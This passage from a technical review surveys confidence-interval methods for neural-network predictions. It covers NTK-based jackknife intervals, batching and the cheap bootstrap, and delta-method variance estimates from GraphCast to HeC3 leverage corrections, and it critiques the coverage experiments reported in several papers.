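
Real training also stops after a finite time. Under gradient flow with learning rate η, the part of the fit along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue μ approaches its final value at the rate 2η(μ/n + λ), so parts with small eigenvalues can take extremely long to converge. Huang and colleagues avoided very long training because it might move the weights too far from their starting values for the linear approximation to hold.

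Early stopping does not affect the PNC subtraction. At any time t, the linearised prediction is u(x0) plus a weighted sum of the entries of y − u, so the initial outputs cancel as long as both networks train for the same time with the same settings. But the formula for V_IJ applies only if training reaches the penalised minimum.

### How wide is wide enough

The theorems take the width to infinity first and then let n grow. For a real network, the error from finite width must also be small compared with the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. Huang and colleagues do not estimate this error, and they suggest reading their work as uncertainty quantification for linearised networks.

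They also assume that a penalised network stays close to its linearised version. Earlier proofs covered training without a penalty. For example, *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) proved that a fully trained, sufficiently wide ReLU network matches kernel regression with the NTK. Those proofs generally rely on the training error falling exponentially to zero, which a penalty prevents.

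Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues supplied the missing proof by showing that the gradient of the penalised loss falls exponentially instead. With high probability over the random start, the predictions of the network and its linearised version differ at all times by at most

C (log q)ᶜ/√q

for inputs of length at most 1, where q is the width of each hidden layer and C and c are constants. The proof requires an activation function whose derivative has no jumps, which excludes ReLU. In experiments on simulated data and three real datasets, the difference shrank as the networks became wider.

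This bound does not determine how fast the width must grow with n, because C depends on the training data. Even if C stayed fixed and the logarithm could be ignored, a width proportional to n would not guarantee exact coverage. With 32 hidden units per training point, 1/√q is 18% of 1/√n at every sample size, so the bound allows an error that stays a constant fraction of the standard error.

Finite width also makes the kernel random. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates the variance of an ensemble into contributions from the random initial function, the random kernel, and their interaction. The two networks in the PNC predictor share their starting weights, so they have the same starting kernel. If both stay linear, the subtraction removes the initial function exactly, but the remaining prediction wᵀy still depends on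 a random kernel, and V_IJ does not include the resulting variation.

*Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* (2025) warns that the eigenvalues of a network's kernels can differ substantially from their infinite-width values when the width is comparable to the number of training points.

Zhu proved that training error falls exponentially for tanh networks of large but finite width, with one hidden layer and no penalty, and checked every step with Lean, software that verifies proofs. In Zhu's examples, the required width is at least 2.5 × 10¹⁵ hidden units for 16 training points and at least 10¹⁶ for 32. It grows roughly as n⁴, where n is the number of training points, if the smallest eigenvalue of the average kernel matrix stays the same. At that rate, 1,024 points would need more than 10²² units.

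Most of this width is needed to keep the kernel from drifting during training. Getting the starting kernel close enough to its average takes about 2 × 10⁸ units for 16 points. A sharper bound for that step, which Zhu takes from earlier work, reduced the step's estimated width by a factor of 36 to 121 in test cases but would not reduce the total width.

These widths are sufficient but not necessary, and the toy network with 1,024 hidden units was already almost linear. The width required for an accurate interval is therefore unknown. None of these finite-width results proves that an infinitesimal jackknife interval has the right coverage.

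Other extensions address Bayesian uncertainty instead. *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024) estimates the posterior covariance by training a few extra predictors. *Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) builds an ensemble from a finite network that has already been trained.

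### What learned features would break

Researchers call training with a fixed kernel "lazy", because the hidden units barely change. In practice, networks usually learn features, meaning their hidden units adapt to the task. Zhu acknowledges that lazy training does not describe this behaviour.

If a network learns features, its kernel depends on the training responses, and so do the weights w. Changing response j by a small amount ε then changes the prediction by

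ε [w_j + Σ_l (y_l − u(x_l)) ∂w_l/∂y_j − Σ_l w_l ∂u(x_l)/∂y_j],

where the last term is zero because the initial output does not depend on the data. The formula for V_IJ includes the first term but not the second, which is the effect of the response on the kernel. The estimate could be too small or too large, depending on whether the two effects reinforce or offset each other.

The PNC subtraction would fail as well. The first network would learn features from the real responses and the second from zeros, so their kernels would differ and the initial outputs would no longer cancel. The regularised target would also change, because its kernel would depend on the relationship between inputs and responses.

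Very wide networks can still learn features. *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* studies infinitely wide networks that learn features because their weights are scaled differently. St-Arnaud (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, even challenges the conclusion that hidden units stay unchanged under the standard NTK scaling. The fixed kernel therefore results from particular ways of setting up and training a network, not from over-parameterisation itself.

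### Computation and the missing test

The infinitesimal jackknife is impractical for large datasets because, like any kernel ridge fit, it requires inverting an n × n kernel matrix. Huang and colleagues advise against using it on such datasets. In standard double precision, the matrix alone takes 20 gigabytes for 50,000 training points and 8 terabytes for a million. The NTK of a deep network also has no simple formula and must be computed layer by layer or approximated from the gradients of a finite network.

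Anyone who can do this computation has little reason to train the networks, because the same inverse gives the infinite-ensemble prediction directly, as wᵀy when ū is zero. The PNC predictor is useful because it avoids the matrix, and computing V_IJ removes that advantage.

The paper's experiments, including those in Appendix F, do not test the infinitesimal jackknife interval. All the paper's coverage results for PNC predictors are for batching and the cheap bootstrap, which retrain the predictor a few times and use the spread of the results to set the interval's width.

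## Intervals from a few retrained networks

An interval can have asymptotically exact coverage without an accurate variance estimate. Batching and the cheap bootstrap, the two methods whose coverage Huang and colleagues tested, retrain the model a few times and use the spread of the results as a rough standard error. Because this standard error is rough, both methods replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier. Neither method uses training residuals, so the standard error is not automatically zero when the model interpolates the training data.

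### Why the unknown variance cancels

Batching splits the training data into k separate batches of n/k points and trains a model on each. Let T̄ be the average of the k predictions at x0 and S their sample standard deviation. Suppose that each prediction is approximately normal around the same target, with the same unknown variance v. Then T̄ misses the target by √(v/k) × Z, where Z is standard normal, and S equals √v × Q, where Q is an independent random factor whose distribution depends only on k. In the ratio

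(T̄ − target) / (S/√k) = Z/Q

the unknown √v has cancelled. The ratio follows Student's t distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, whose quantiles supply the multiplier.

For example, suppose two batches give predictions of 1.2 and 1.6. The average is 1.4 and S/√2 is 0.2. With one degree of freedom the 95% multiplier is 12.7, so the interval extends 2.54 on either side of 1.4.

The cheap bootstrap comes from Lam (2022), in *A Cheap Bootstrap Method for Fast Inference*. It keeps the prediction T from the full dataset, draws R bootstrap samples, and retrains on each to get predictions T\*₁, …, T\*_R. The interval is T ± tS, where

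S² = (1/R) Σ (T\*ⱼ − T)²

and t is the multiplier for R degrees of freedom.

Batches are independent because they share no data, whereas a bootstrap sample reuses the original points. Lam's proof shows that T\* − T is still asymptotically independent of the error of T, because when the ordinary bootstrap works, T\* − T has approximately the same normal distribution for any dataset. This distribution has the same variance as the error of T, so the variance again cancels in the ratio (T − target)/|T\* − T|. With one resample, the ratio tends to Z₀/|Z₁|, where Z₀ and Z₁ are independent standard normal variables.

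Hadamard differentiability is enough for the ordinary bootstrap, and therefore the cheap bootstrap, to work. Both retraining methods give valid intervals even for the earlier example, the function u + u² sin(1/u) of a sample mean, for which the infinitesimal jackknife variance estimate is inconsistent.

Having more parameters than data is still a problem for the cheap bootstrap. *Bootstrap in High Dimension with Low Computation* (2022) extends the method's guarantee to problems whose dimension grows nearly as fast as the sample size. But in El Karoui and Purdom's least-squares simulations with half as many parameters as data points, the ordinary bootstrap variance was 2.8 times the true variance. A nominal 95% cheap bootstrap interval from four resamples would cover the true value about 99% of the time if its variance were inflated that much.

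Huang and colleagues apply both methods to their PNC predictor, which subtracts a second network's output to remove the effect of random initialisation. They prove that the intervals have asymptotically exact coverage of the regularised target for any k ≥ 2 and R ≥ 1. The proofs require the same very wide networks and fixed positive penalty as their infinitesimal jackknife interval, but computing the intervals does not require inverting a kernel matrix.

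### The price of using few networks

Each PNC predictor requires two networks, so an interval requires at least four, either for two batches or for the original fit and one resample. Lam calculated how the average width of cheap bootstrap intervals depends on the number of resamples. In large samples, batching intervals with the same degrees of freedom have the same average width.

| Degrees of freedom | Networks trained | 95% multiplier | Average half-width, in true standard errors | Excess over 1.96 |
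|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.71 | 10.14 | 417% |
| 2 | 6 | 4.30 | 3.81 | 95% |
| 3 | 8 | 3.18 | 2.93 | 50% |
| 4 | 10 | 2.78 | 2.61 | 33% |
| 10 | 22 | 2.23 | 2.17 | 11% |

Intervals from four networks also vary widely in width, and their half-width has a standard deviation of 7.7 standard errors. Adding the next few networks gives most of the improvement.

Such wide intervals can have high coverage despite serious errors. If the bias is two standard errors, the usual normal interval covers 48% of the time, but a cheap bootstrap interval from one resample covers about 87% of the time. If the spread of the refits is half what it should be, the two intervals cover 67% and 90% of the time. Good coverage from a few networks is therefore weak evidence that the bias is small or the spread is accurate.

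The interval can be valid without the PNC predictor. In the infinite-width limit, an untrained network's output is normally distributed, so the procedural variability of an ordinary network is normal too. Batching can treat this variability as part of v, and two ordinary networks then give a valid interval.

The subtraction does not always make intervals narrower for a given number of networks, either. Suppose the data variance is 1 for a model trained on all the data, and the procedural variance is 4 for each network. If four ordinary networks are each trained on a quarter of the data, their average has variance 1 + 4/4 = 2, and the interval's average half-width is 4.1. Using four networks to form two PNC predictors instead gives an average half-width of 10.1. With eight networks, the average half-widths are 2.8 for ordinary networks and 2.9 for PNC predictors. The PNC predictor gains the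 advantage as n grows, because the data variance shrinks while the procedural variance does not. It also allows larger batches, which usually means less bias.

### The coverage experiments of 2023

Huang and colleagues tested their intervals on the sum-of-sines data described earlier, using a test input with every coordinate equal to 0.1. They generated 100 datasets for each combination of the number of inputs d (2 to 16) and n (128 to 1,024). According to their Appendix F, they used four batches or four resamples, so each interval required eight or ten networks, more than the minimum of four.

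The comparison method was dropout, which switches off random units in one trained network and measures how much the prediction varies. The dropout rate was tuned so that the dropout intervals were about as wide as the others or wider. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, with average widths in brackets.

| d | n | Batching | Cheap bootstrap | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 98% (0.044) | 98% (0.057) | 93% (0.056) |
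| 2 | 1,024 | 96% (0.015) | 97% (0.021) | 96% (0.029) |
| 16 | 128 | 95% (0.107) | 99% (0.157) | 99% (0.157) |
| 16 | 1,024 | 95% (0.039) | 97% (0.055) | 87% (0.076) |

Coverage estimates from a hundred repetitions are rough. An observed 95% is compatible with true coverage from 88.7% to 98.4%, and an observed 87% with 78.8% to 92.9%. Dropout's shortfall in the last row is therefore real, but the difference there between batching and the cheap bootstrap could be due to chance.

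Pooling all 16 combinations gives a more precise estimate of coverage. Nominal 95% intervals covered 97.3% of the time with batching and 98.7% with the cheap bootstrap, each over 1,600 intervals. If the true coverage were 95%, these averages would have a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so both methods covered too often. Their nominal 90% intervals covered 94.1% and 96.6% of the time. Huang and colleagues count any coverage at or above the nominal level as a success, but intervals with asymptotically exact coverage should match the nominal level in large samples.

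The widths do not match the theory either. The cheap bootstrap intervals should be 11% narrower than the batching intervals, because they have four degrees of freedom rather than three, but they were 25% to 56% wider. One possible cause is procedural variability that the PNC predictor does not remove because real networks have finite width and stop training early. Batching divides the variance from this source by four by averaging four batches, while the cheap bootstrap counts it twice, once in the original fit and once in each resample. If this leftover variance were as large as the data variance, the cheap bootstrap intervals would be 38% wider, which is within the observed range.

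On a second simulated function, the sum of x sin x over the inputs, they were 2.8 to 4.9 times as wide as the batching intervals. Leftover procedural variability could make them at most 2.5 times as wide, so it cannot account for that difference.

These functions are also easy to fit, because the sine stays within about 0.0005 of a straight line over the input range of 0 to 0.2, and the test input is at the centre of the data. For d = 16 and n = 1,024, the true value is 1.5973, and the midpoints of the batching intervals averaged 1.5976. Their bias was therefore negligible, but the experiment does not show how the intervals behave where a function bends sharply. Dropout's midpoints averaged 1.6079, so bias probably contributed to its low coverage.

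Huang and colleagues also used three real datasets, on Boston house prices, concrete strength and the energy use of buildings. The true regression function is unknown for these datasets, so they treated the recorded response at each test input as the true value and created 40 versions of the training data by adding fresh noise to the responses. Across 15 test inputs, coverage was 97.5–100% for batching, 92.5–100% for the cheap bootstrap and 67.5–90% for dropout. The training inputs were the same in every version, so these tests leave out the variation from sampling new inputs.

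### Counting training noise once

A standard way to bootstrap a network is to retrain it on many bootstrap samples and measure how much the new predictions differ from the original. Ben Arie and Gorfine (2024), in *Confidence Intervals and Simultaneous Confidence Bands Based on Deep Learning*, show that this counts the procedural variance, which comes from training noise, twice. If the data and the training procedure contribute uncorrelated errors with variances v₁ and v₂, a single network's prediction has variance v₁ + v₂. The difference between a bootstrap network's prediction and the original network's has variance v₁ + 2v₂, because each network has its own training noise. With v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 4, the intervals are 34% too wide, and a nominal 95% interval has 99% coverage.

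Their remedy is to train 100 networks on the original data and measure how far the bootstrap predictions deviate from the average prediction of those networks. With 200 bootstrap samples, each analysis took 300 networks. Measuring the spread of the bootstrap predictions around their own average would also remove the extra v₂, without the 100 additional networks, as long as resampling does not shift the average prediction.

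Lam uses this second approach in a version of the cheap bootstrap for deep ensembles. With R resamples, the method has R − 1 degrees of freedom, and its coverage is asymptotically exact if the original and resampled ensembles are the same size. The proof allows that size to grow in proportion to n. Lam tried the method on ensembles of five networks but reported only the intervals' widths, not their coverage.

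Ben Arie and Gorfine tested their method on survival data, where the aim is to estimate the probability that a patient is still alive at each point in time. They built bands meant to contain the whole survival curve. In five simulated settings with 1,000 to 10,000 patients, the ordinary bootstrap bands contained the true curve too often, and the corrected bands had coverage reasonably close to the nominal level. In one setting, good coverage required networks with six layers, which they attribute to bias in shallower networks. The method assumes that bias is much smaller than the standard error. The reported coverage is an average over 1,000 test patients.

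### When bootstrap intervals cover too rarely

The opposite failure appears in Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*. Their method divides the data into four parts:

1. A network trained on part one estimates the regression function.
2. A second network estimates how the noise variance depends on the input, using the first network's errors on part two.
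3. At the inputs in part three, the method creates artificial responses by adding resampled noise to the first network's predictions. It repeats this 2,500 times and trains a new network each time.
4. The errors of these networks on part four help to set the half-width, which is the same for every input. The centre is the average of 1,000 of the networks.

They compared this with a naive residual bootstrap, which takes quantiles of the predictions from the networks refitted in step three, and with an ordinary bootstrap that resamples data points. The table shows the range of coverage over five test functions and sample sizes of 20,000, 50,000 and 100,000.

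| Nominal level | Proposed method | Naive residual bootstrap | Ordinary bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90–92% | 33–53% | 77–97% |
| 95% | 95–96% | 13–39% | 53–96% |
| 99% | 99–100% | 15–45% | 45–97% |

Madrid Padilla and colleagues attribute the gap to bias, which only their half-width allows for. The naive bootstrap generates its artificial responses from the first network, so the refitted networks scatter around that network's function instead of f. Their spread doesn't measure how far that function is from f.

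Refitting can also double the bias. If the first network has smoothed away part of a peak, a network trained on its output smooths the peak again. A bias of 0.95 standard errors would reduce the coverage of a 90% interval to 75%, and twice that bias would reduce it to 40%, which is within the reported range. The proposed interval has roughly the same centre as the naive one, so its better coverage comes from its width. For the first test function with 20,000 points, the proposed 90% interval was 3.2 times as wide as the naive one and had 91% coverage, compared with 33% for the naive interval.

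However, the exact figures are hard to trust. In 10 of the 15 cases, the naive 95% intervals were narrower on average than the 90% intervals, sometimes more than 30 times narrower. This cannot happen if both are quantiles of the same predictions. For the third function with 20,000 points, the ordinary bootstrap's coverage fell from 89% to 54% and then 45% as the nominal level rose from 90% to 95% and 99%.

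The proposed method's interval widths are also puzzling. Its published formula implies that 99% intervals should be at least 3.2 times as wide as 90% intervals, but the ratio was smaller in 14 of the 15 cases, and only 1.4 in one of them. Bias is a convincing reason for bootstrap intervals to cover their target too rarely, but these tables do not reliably show how large the bias is.

The networks in this comparison were not over-parameterised, either. They had two hidden layers of 64 units, or about 4,400 to 4,900 parameters, and even a quarter of the smallest dataset contained 5,000 points. The coverage is also averaged over new inputs rather than calculated at a fixed x0.

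### Comparisons with sandwich intervals

None of these experiments included an infinitesimal jackknife interval, but work from 2025 and 2026 on related problems provides some indirect evidence. *Likelihood-Free Inference via Structured Score Matching* (2026) compares three types of interval for a statistical model's parameters. The sandwich variance and the bootstrap performed very similarly, and both did better than a formula that assumes the model is correct. This agrees with the classical theory, but the intervals were for parameters, not for a network's predictions.

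*Frequentist Uncertainties on Neural Density Ratios with wifi Ensembles* (2025) tests normal intervals for a weighted sum of networks that estimates the ratio of two probability densities. The networks are trained on separate parts of the data or on bootstrap samples, and the weights are fitted afterwards. Within each coverage test, the networks stay fixed and only the weights change from trial to trial, so the tests check the uncertainty in the weights, which are far fewer than the networks' parameters.

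*Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* comes closest to regression with a wide network, and tests normal intervals and bootstraps. Its networks have fixed random hidden weights, and only the output weights are fitted, by ridge regression. As the number of hidden units grows, their outputs become more redundant, and the smallest eigenvalue of the outputs' covariance matrix tends to zero. The paper proves that a residual-based variance estimate can still be consistent.

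The main requirement is that the prediction not depend mainly on directions in the space of output weights that the ridge penalty λ suppresses. If the prediction depends on a single direction, and that direction is an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ, the ratio μ/(μ + λ) must not become too small. The theory treats the random hidden weights as fixed, so the interval leaves out the variation that a new draw of those weights would cause.

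Bootstrapping still requires a small bias. The intervals mentioned at the start, which had coverage below 50% near a sharp peak, were bootstrap intervals for ReLU networks of this kind.

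## Variance estimates for large networks by linearisation, 1990 to 2026

When a network is large, retraining it even a few times is expensive. Linearisation needs only the network already trained. It treats f̂(x0) as a linear function of the parameters near their trained values, which gives

variance of f̂(x0) ≈ g₀ᵀCg₀,

where g₀ is the gradient of the prediction with respect to the parameters and C is an estimate of the parameters' covariance matrix. This is the delta method. Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt (2025), in *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances*, trace its use on network outputs to Denker and LeCun in 1990. Tibshirani in 1996 and Rivals and Personnaz in 2000 also used linearisation to get confidence intervals, but only for the small networks of the time, according to Nodet and George (2026), in *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions*.

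The formula has not changed since. Later work concerns which matrix C to use and how to compute with it for large networks. A network with a million parameters has a covariance matrix with a trillion entries.

### Three covariance matrices

Suppose the loss is a negative log-likelihood, which for normal noise is the squared error divided by 2σ². There are three standard choices of C:

- **The inverse Fisher matrix, F⁻¹/n.** F is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over responses drawn from the model itself. Many methods use the observed responses instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix F̂.
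- **The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹/n.**
- **The sandwich, H⁻¹F̂H⁻¹/n.** This is the infinitesimal jackknife.

In the classical setting, all three approach the same limit if the model, including its noise distribution, is correct. The first two depend on that assumption, while the sandwich allows for unequal noise variance and a wrong model.

A one-parameter model shows how the formulas differ when the noise is unequal. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the prediction at training point i, rᵢ the residual there, and σ̂² the mean squared residual. The last column gives the value of each formula for the earlier three-point example, with a line through the origin and x0 = 2.

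| Choice | Variance of the parameter | Variance of the prediction, three-point example |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse empirical Fisher | σ̂⁴ / Σgᵢ²rᵢ² | 0.153 |
| Inverse Hessian | σ̂² / Σgᵢ² | 0.184 |
| Sandwich | Σgᵢ²rᵢ² / (Σgᵢ²)² | 0.220 |

The inverse Hessian is the geometric mean of the sandwich and the inverse empirical Fisher. If residuals are largest where gradients are large, the sandwich is larger than the inverse Hessian by some factor, as it should be, but the inverse empirical Fisher is smaller by the same factor, so it responds to unequal noise in the wrong direction.

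Schmitt and colleagues interpret the first two matrices in ways that do not require a correct model. With the inverse empirical Fisher, the formula measures how unusual the test gradient is relative to the training gradients. With the inverse Hessian, it measures how far the prediction would move if an adversary added a training point at x0. Both are reasonable warning signals, but neither is the variance of f̂(x0) over new samples.

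### What a Laplace approximation counts as variance

The Laplace approximation treats the parameters as normally distributed around their trained values, with the inverse Hessian of the penalised loss as covariance. The penalty acts as a prior distribution.

Let the penalty be (λ/2)‖θ‖², added to the average loss, and consider an eigenvector along which the data contribute curvature μ. If the model is correct, then along that direction

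Laplace variance = 1/[n(μ + λ)],

sampling variance = μ/[n(μ + λ)²].

The Laplace estimate exceeds the sandwich estimate by λ/[n(μ + λ)²], which equals the squared bias that the penalty causes, averaged over parameters drawn from the prior. The Laplace approximation therefore estimates a mean squared error, whereas the sandwich estimates only the variance.

The distinction matters most when p exceeds n, because most directions then have μ close to zero. In those directions, the Laplace variance is 1/(nλ) and the sandwich variance is zero. A test input unlike the training data often has a gradient along such directions, so the Laplace interval widens at that input and the sandwich interval may not. The extra width comes from λ, not from the data. It is right on average for functions drawn from the prior, but is not guaranteed to be right for the particular f that generated the data.

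### Making the matrix small enough

Four approximations are common:

| Approximation | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Each parameter's own curvature | All correlations between parameters |
| Leading eigenvectors | The K directions of greatest curvature | Differences among the remaining eigenvalues |
| Last layer only | The full matrix for the final weights | Uncertainty in all earlier layers |
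| EKFAC | An approximate matrix for each layer | Correlations between layers, and some within each layer |

The diagonal version requires the least computation and has the largest error of scale. Suppose two parameters have equal curvature and a correlation of 0.9 in the Fisher matrix. The diagonal approximation makes the variance 1.9 times too large if the prediction depends on their sum, and ten times too small if it depends on their difference.

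In a wide network, the diagonal Fisher approximation can give a much larger variance than the full matrix. With squared loss, equal noise variance σ² and no damping, the diagonal variance averages exactly pσ²/n over the n training inputs, where p is the number of parameters. If p is 100 times n, a typical standard error is ten times the standard deviation of the noise. With any positive damping, the corresponding average for the full matrix is at most σ².

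Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Classification by the Delta Method*, used leading eigenvectors. Let μ_k be the kth largest eigenvalue, now including the penalty λ, and c_k the component of g₀ along its eigenvector. Their estimate is

(1/n) [ Σ c_k²/μ_k + (‖g₀‖² − Σ c_k²)/μ̃ ],

where both sums run over the K leading eigenvectors. The second term covers every other direction at once, using a single value μ̃ between λ and μ_K. Setting μ̃ to each of these extremes bounds the error, which vanishes if μ_K has already fallen to λ.

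An application of the delta method to an MNIST network with 93,322 parameters used 1,500 leading eigenvectors. The amount of computation is proportional to Kpn, where K is the number of eigenvectors, p the number of parameters and n the number of training examples. *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning* (2021) notes that the method leaves training unchanged but requires the gradient to be close to zero when training ends.

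The second term made little difference for ordinary test images, whose gradients were almost zero in the remaining directions. It mattered for an image unlike the training data, whose estimated uncertainty settled after about 600 eigenvectors with the term included but was still rising at 1,500 without it.

Nilsen and colleagues also trained 16 networks that differed only in their random starts. The large eigenvalues of the Hessian were stable across the networks, but the smallest ones varied greatly and some were negative. The researchers treated the smallest eigenvalues as noise and replaced them with values near λ.

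Across test images, the three choices of C gave almost perfectly correlated uncertainties that differed in absolute level. The choice should therefore matter little for ranking images by uncertainty, but the correlation does not show which level is right. Their sandwich estimator also differs from the infinitesimal jackknife because they add λ to the diagonal of its middle matrix. In directions the data do not inform, their estimator gives a variance of 1/(nλ), as the Laplace approximation does, whereas the infinitesimal jackknife gives zero.

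EKFAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker factorisation) treats each layer separately. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix for the weights has a trillion entries. EKFAC instead builds two matrices of a million entries each, one from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. It combines their eigenvectors into a million directions in the space of weights, then measures the curvature along each direction and ignores any correlation between directions.

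### A second fit in place of an inverse

Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, avoid the matrix altogether by fitting the model twice. The second fit includes a small reward for a higher prediction at x0, and minimises

Σ ℓᵢ(θ) − ε f_θ(x0).

At its minimum, Σ∇ℓᵢ = εg₀. Differentiating with respect to ε at zero gives nH(dθ/dε) = g₀, so the prediction rises at the rate

g₀ᵀH⁻¹g₀/n,

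which is the delta-method variance with the inverse Hessian. If the data hold the prediction firmly in place, a small reward hardly moves it. In practice the estimate is the increase in the prediction divided by ε. A fixed ε works as n grows, because the summed loss grows while the reward does not. With ε = 1, the estimated variance is simply the increase.

The method needs very precise training. If the standard error is 0.01 and ε = 1, the prediction should rise by only 0.0001, and any drift from unfinished training is added to that. At exact global minima the second prediction is never lower than the first, but poor training can make it lower and so produce a negative variance estimate. The theorems assume a positive definite Fisher matrix and a correct likelihood. The second fit must be repeated for each test input.

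Kallus and McInerney leave general loss functions to future work, but the same second fit could also be used to compute the infinitesimal jackknife variance. As ε increases from zero, the loss at training point i changes at the rate ∇ℓᵢᵀH⁻¹g₀/n, which is −IFᵢ/n. The squares of these n rates therefore sum to V_IJ, which is 0.220 in the three-point example.

Kallus and McInerney tested their method on networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. On a simulated quadratic function, they compared the estimates with the variance over 50 fresh datasets. Values of ε below 0.01 gave poor estimates, probably because of numerical error, while ε = 0.512 did better than the ordinary delta method. On MNIST, the method took 303 seconds, compared with 7,164 for a bootstrap with 50 refits. They describe its coverage in the classification tests as good, based on a plot, but give no coverage rates.

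### Delta variances in a weather model

Schmitt and colleagues applied the diagonal version to GraphCast, a network that forecasts the weather six hours ahead and runs repeatedly on its own output to reach ten days. They retrained a smaller version with half as many layers, on a 4-degree grid instead of a 0.25-degree one. They estimated the variance of quantities computed from the forecasts, such as rainfall at a capital city or the cube of wind speed, which indicates the power of a wind turbine. The formula needs only the gradient of the final quantity, taken through all the forecasting steps.

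The evaluation covered 126 such quantities and two network designs, with about 6,000 test forecasts from 2018 to 2021 for each combination. Three scores measured how well the estimated uncertainty tracked forecast errors: the correlation between the two, the fall in average error after discarding the most uncertain forecasts, and the likelihood of the observed weather. Ensembles of ten networks scored highest on average. Delta variances scored close to them and required one gradient computation, compared with ten forecasts for the ensemble.

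None of these scores measures whether the variance estimates are the right size. The correlation and discarding scores do not depend on scale. For the likelihood, Schmitt and colleagues modelled the error variance as α + βν, where ν is the estimated variance, and fitted α and β to earlier data. An estimate 1,000 times too large would get the same score, because the fitted β would be 1,000 times smaller. They also chose the damping for each quantity from powers of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹. At the upper end of that range, the damping can be so much larger than the curvature that the ranking depends only on the length of the gradient.

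Their simplest recipe shows how far the scale can drift. The Adam optimiser already stores a running average νⱼ of the squared gradient for each parameter j, so they estimate the variance as

(1/n) Σ g₀ⱼ²/(νⱼ + ε),

where ε is now a small damping constant. But νⱼ comes from the gradient of a loss summed over a batch, without division by σ². For a single parameter near the minimum, with batches of b points and negligible damping, the result is about 1/(bσ⁴) times the correct variance. With b = 32 and σ = 1, it is 32 times too small. With σ = 0.1, it is about 300 times too large. More noise even lowers the estimate. The factor is the same for every input, so the ranking survives.

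Schmitt and colleagues improved the scores further by using held-out data to rescale each layer's contribution. The rescaled result is a better predictor of error, but it is no longer an estimate of sampling variance.

### Separating noisy data from scarce data

Nodet and George adapt two estimates from linear regression. They linearise the trained network, so that the gradients gᵢ take the place of the inputs. The weight of response i in the prediction and its leverage are then

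aᵢ = g₀ᵀ(Σ gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹gᵢ and hᵢ = gᵢᵀ(Σ gⱼgⱼᵀ + λI)⁻¹gᵢ.

The two estimates are

Ho = σ̂² Σ aᵢ²,

HeC3 = Σ aᵢ²rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)².

Ho assumes that the noise variance is the same for every observation. HeC3 is the leave-one-out formula HC3, which divides each squared residual by (1 − hᵢ)², where hᵢ is the observation's leverage. Without this correction, HeC3 would be the infinitesimal jackknife, apart from centring. The correction matters for over-parameterised networks because it can keep HeC3 from shrinking to zero with the training residuals.

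Multiplied by σ̂², the ratio HeC3/Ho is a weighted average of squared leave-one-out residuals, with weights proportional to aᵢ². A high ratio means that the training points with the most weight in the prediction have unusually large errors. This suggests noisy data, whereas high values of both estimates suggest scarce data.

For large networks, Nodet and George approximate the matrices with EKFAC. Exact leverages lie between 0 and 1, but approximate ones can exceed 1, so Nodet and George clip them at 0.9999. The squared residual of a clipped point is multiplied by 100 million, so one such point can dominate the sum unless its residual is almost zero.

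Nodet and George tested the variance most directly on a network with 100 hidden units, trained on noisy observations of sin(x)/x. They generated 100 datasets in each of three settings and compared two estimates, Ho and HeC3, with the actual variation among the fits. When the noise was equal across inputs and the inputs were normally distributed, both estimates agreed well with the simulations. When the noise was concentrated near x = 0, HeC3 matched closely, but Ho was too small there and too large elsewhere. When training points were rare near x = 0, HeC3 matched the total variation, while Ho matched only the much smaller variation due to noise. With 100 datasets, each simulated standard deviation has a sampling error of about 7%, so large errors of scale would have been visible. These results support HeC3 as a variance estimate in a small one-dimensional problem, but Nodet and George did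 not count how often intervals contained the true function.

The next test was whether the estimates could distinguish noisy data from missing data. The ten MNIST digits were merged at random into two classes, images of one digit were given random labels, and another digit was removed from the training set. The test was repeated on Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a random test image from the affected group has a higher score than a random image from outside it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

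| Dataset and group | Ho | HeC3 | HeC3 ÷ Ho |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, noisy labels | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, missing digit | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Fashion-MNIST, noisy labels | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, missing item | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.58 |

The ratio identifies noisy groups almost perfectly. Ho scored 0.84 on MNIST, so in practice it was not blind to unequal noise, although Nodet and George describe it that way. Missing groups were harder to find, possibly because both formulas, like the damped infinitesimal jackknife, ignore directions in which the training data have no curvature, so an image completely unlike the training data can get a low variance.

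The estimates also helped to predict which mistakes more training would correct. On MNIST, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.91 for mistakes that disappeared after training on cleaned labels. For mistakes that disappeared after adding the missing digit, HeC3 had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the ratio.

Finally, they used the estimates to find misclassified images in CIFAR-10, and compared them with an ensemble of ten networks.

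| Method | ResNet | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-network ensemble | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| HeC3, all layers | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Ho, all layers | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| HeC3, last layer | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Ho, last layer | 0.67 | 0.68 |

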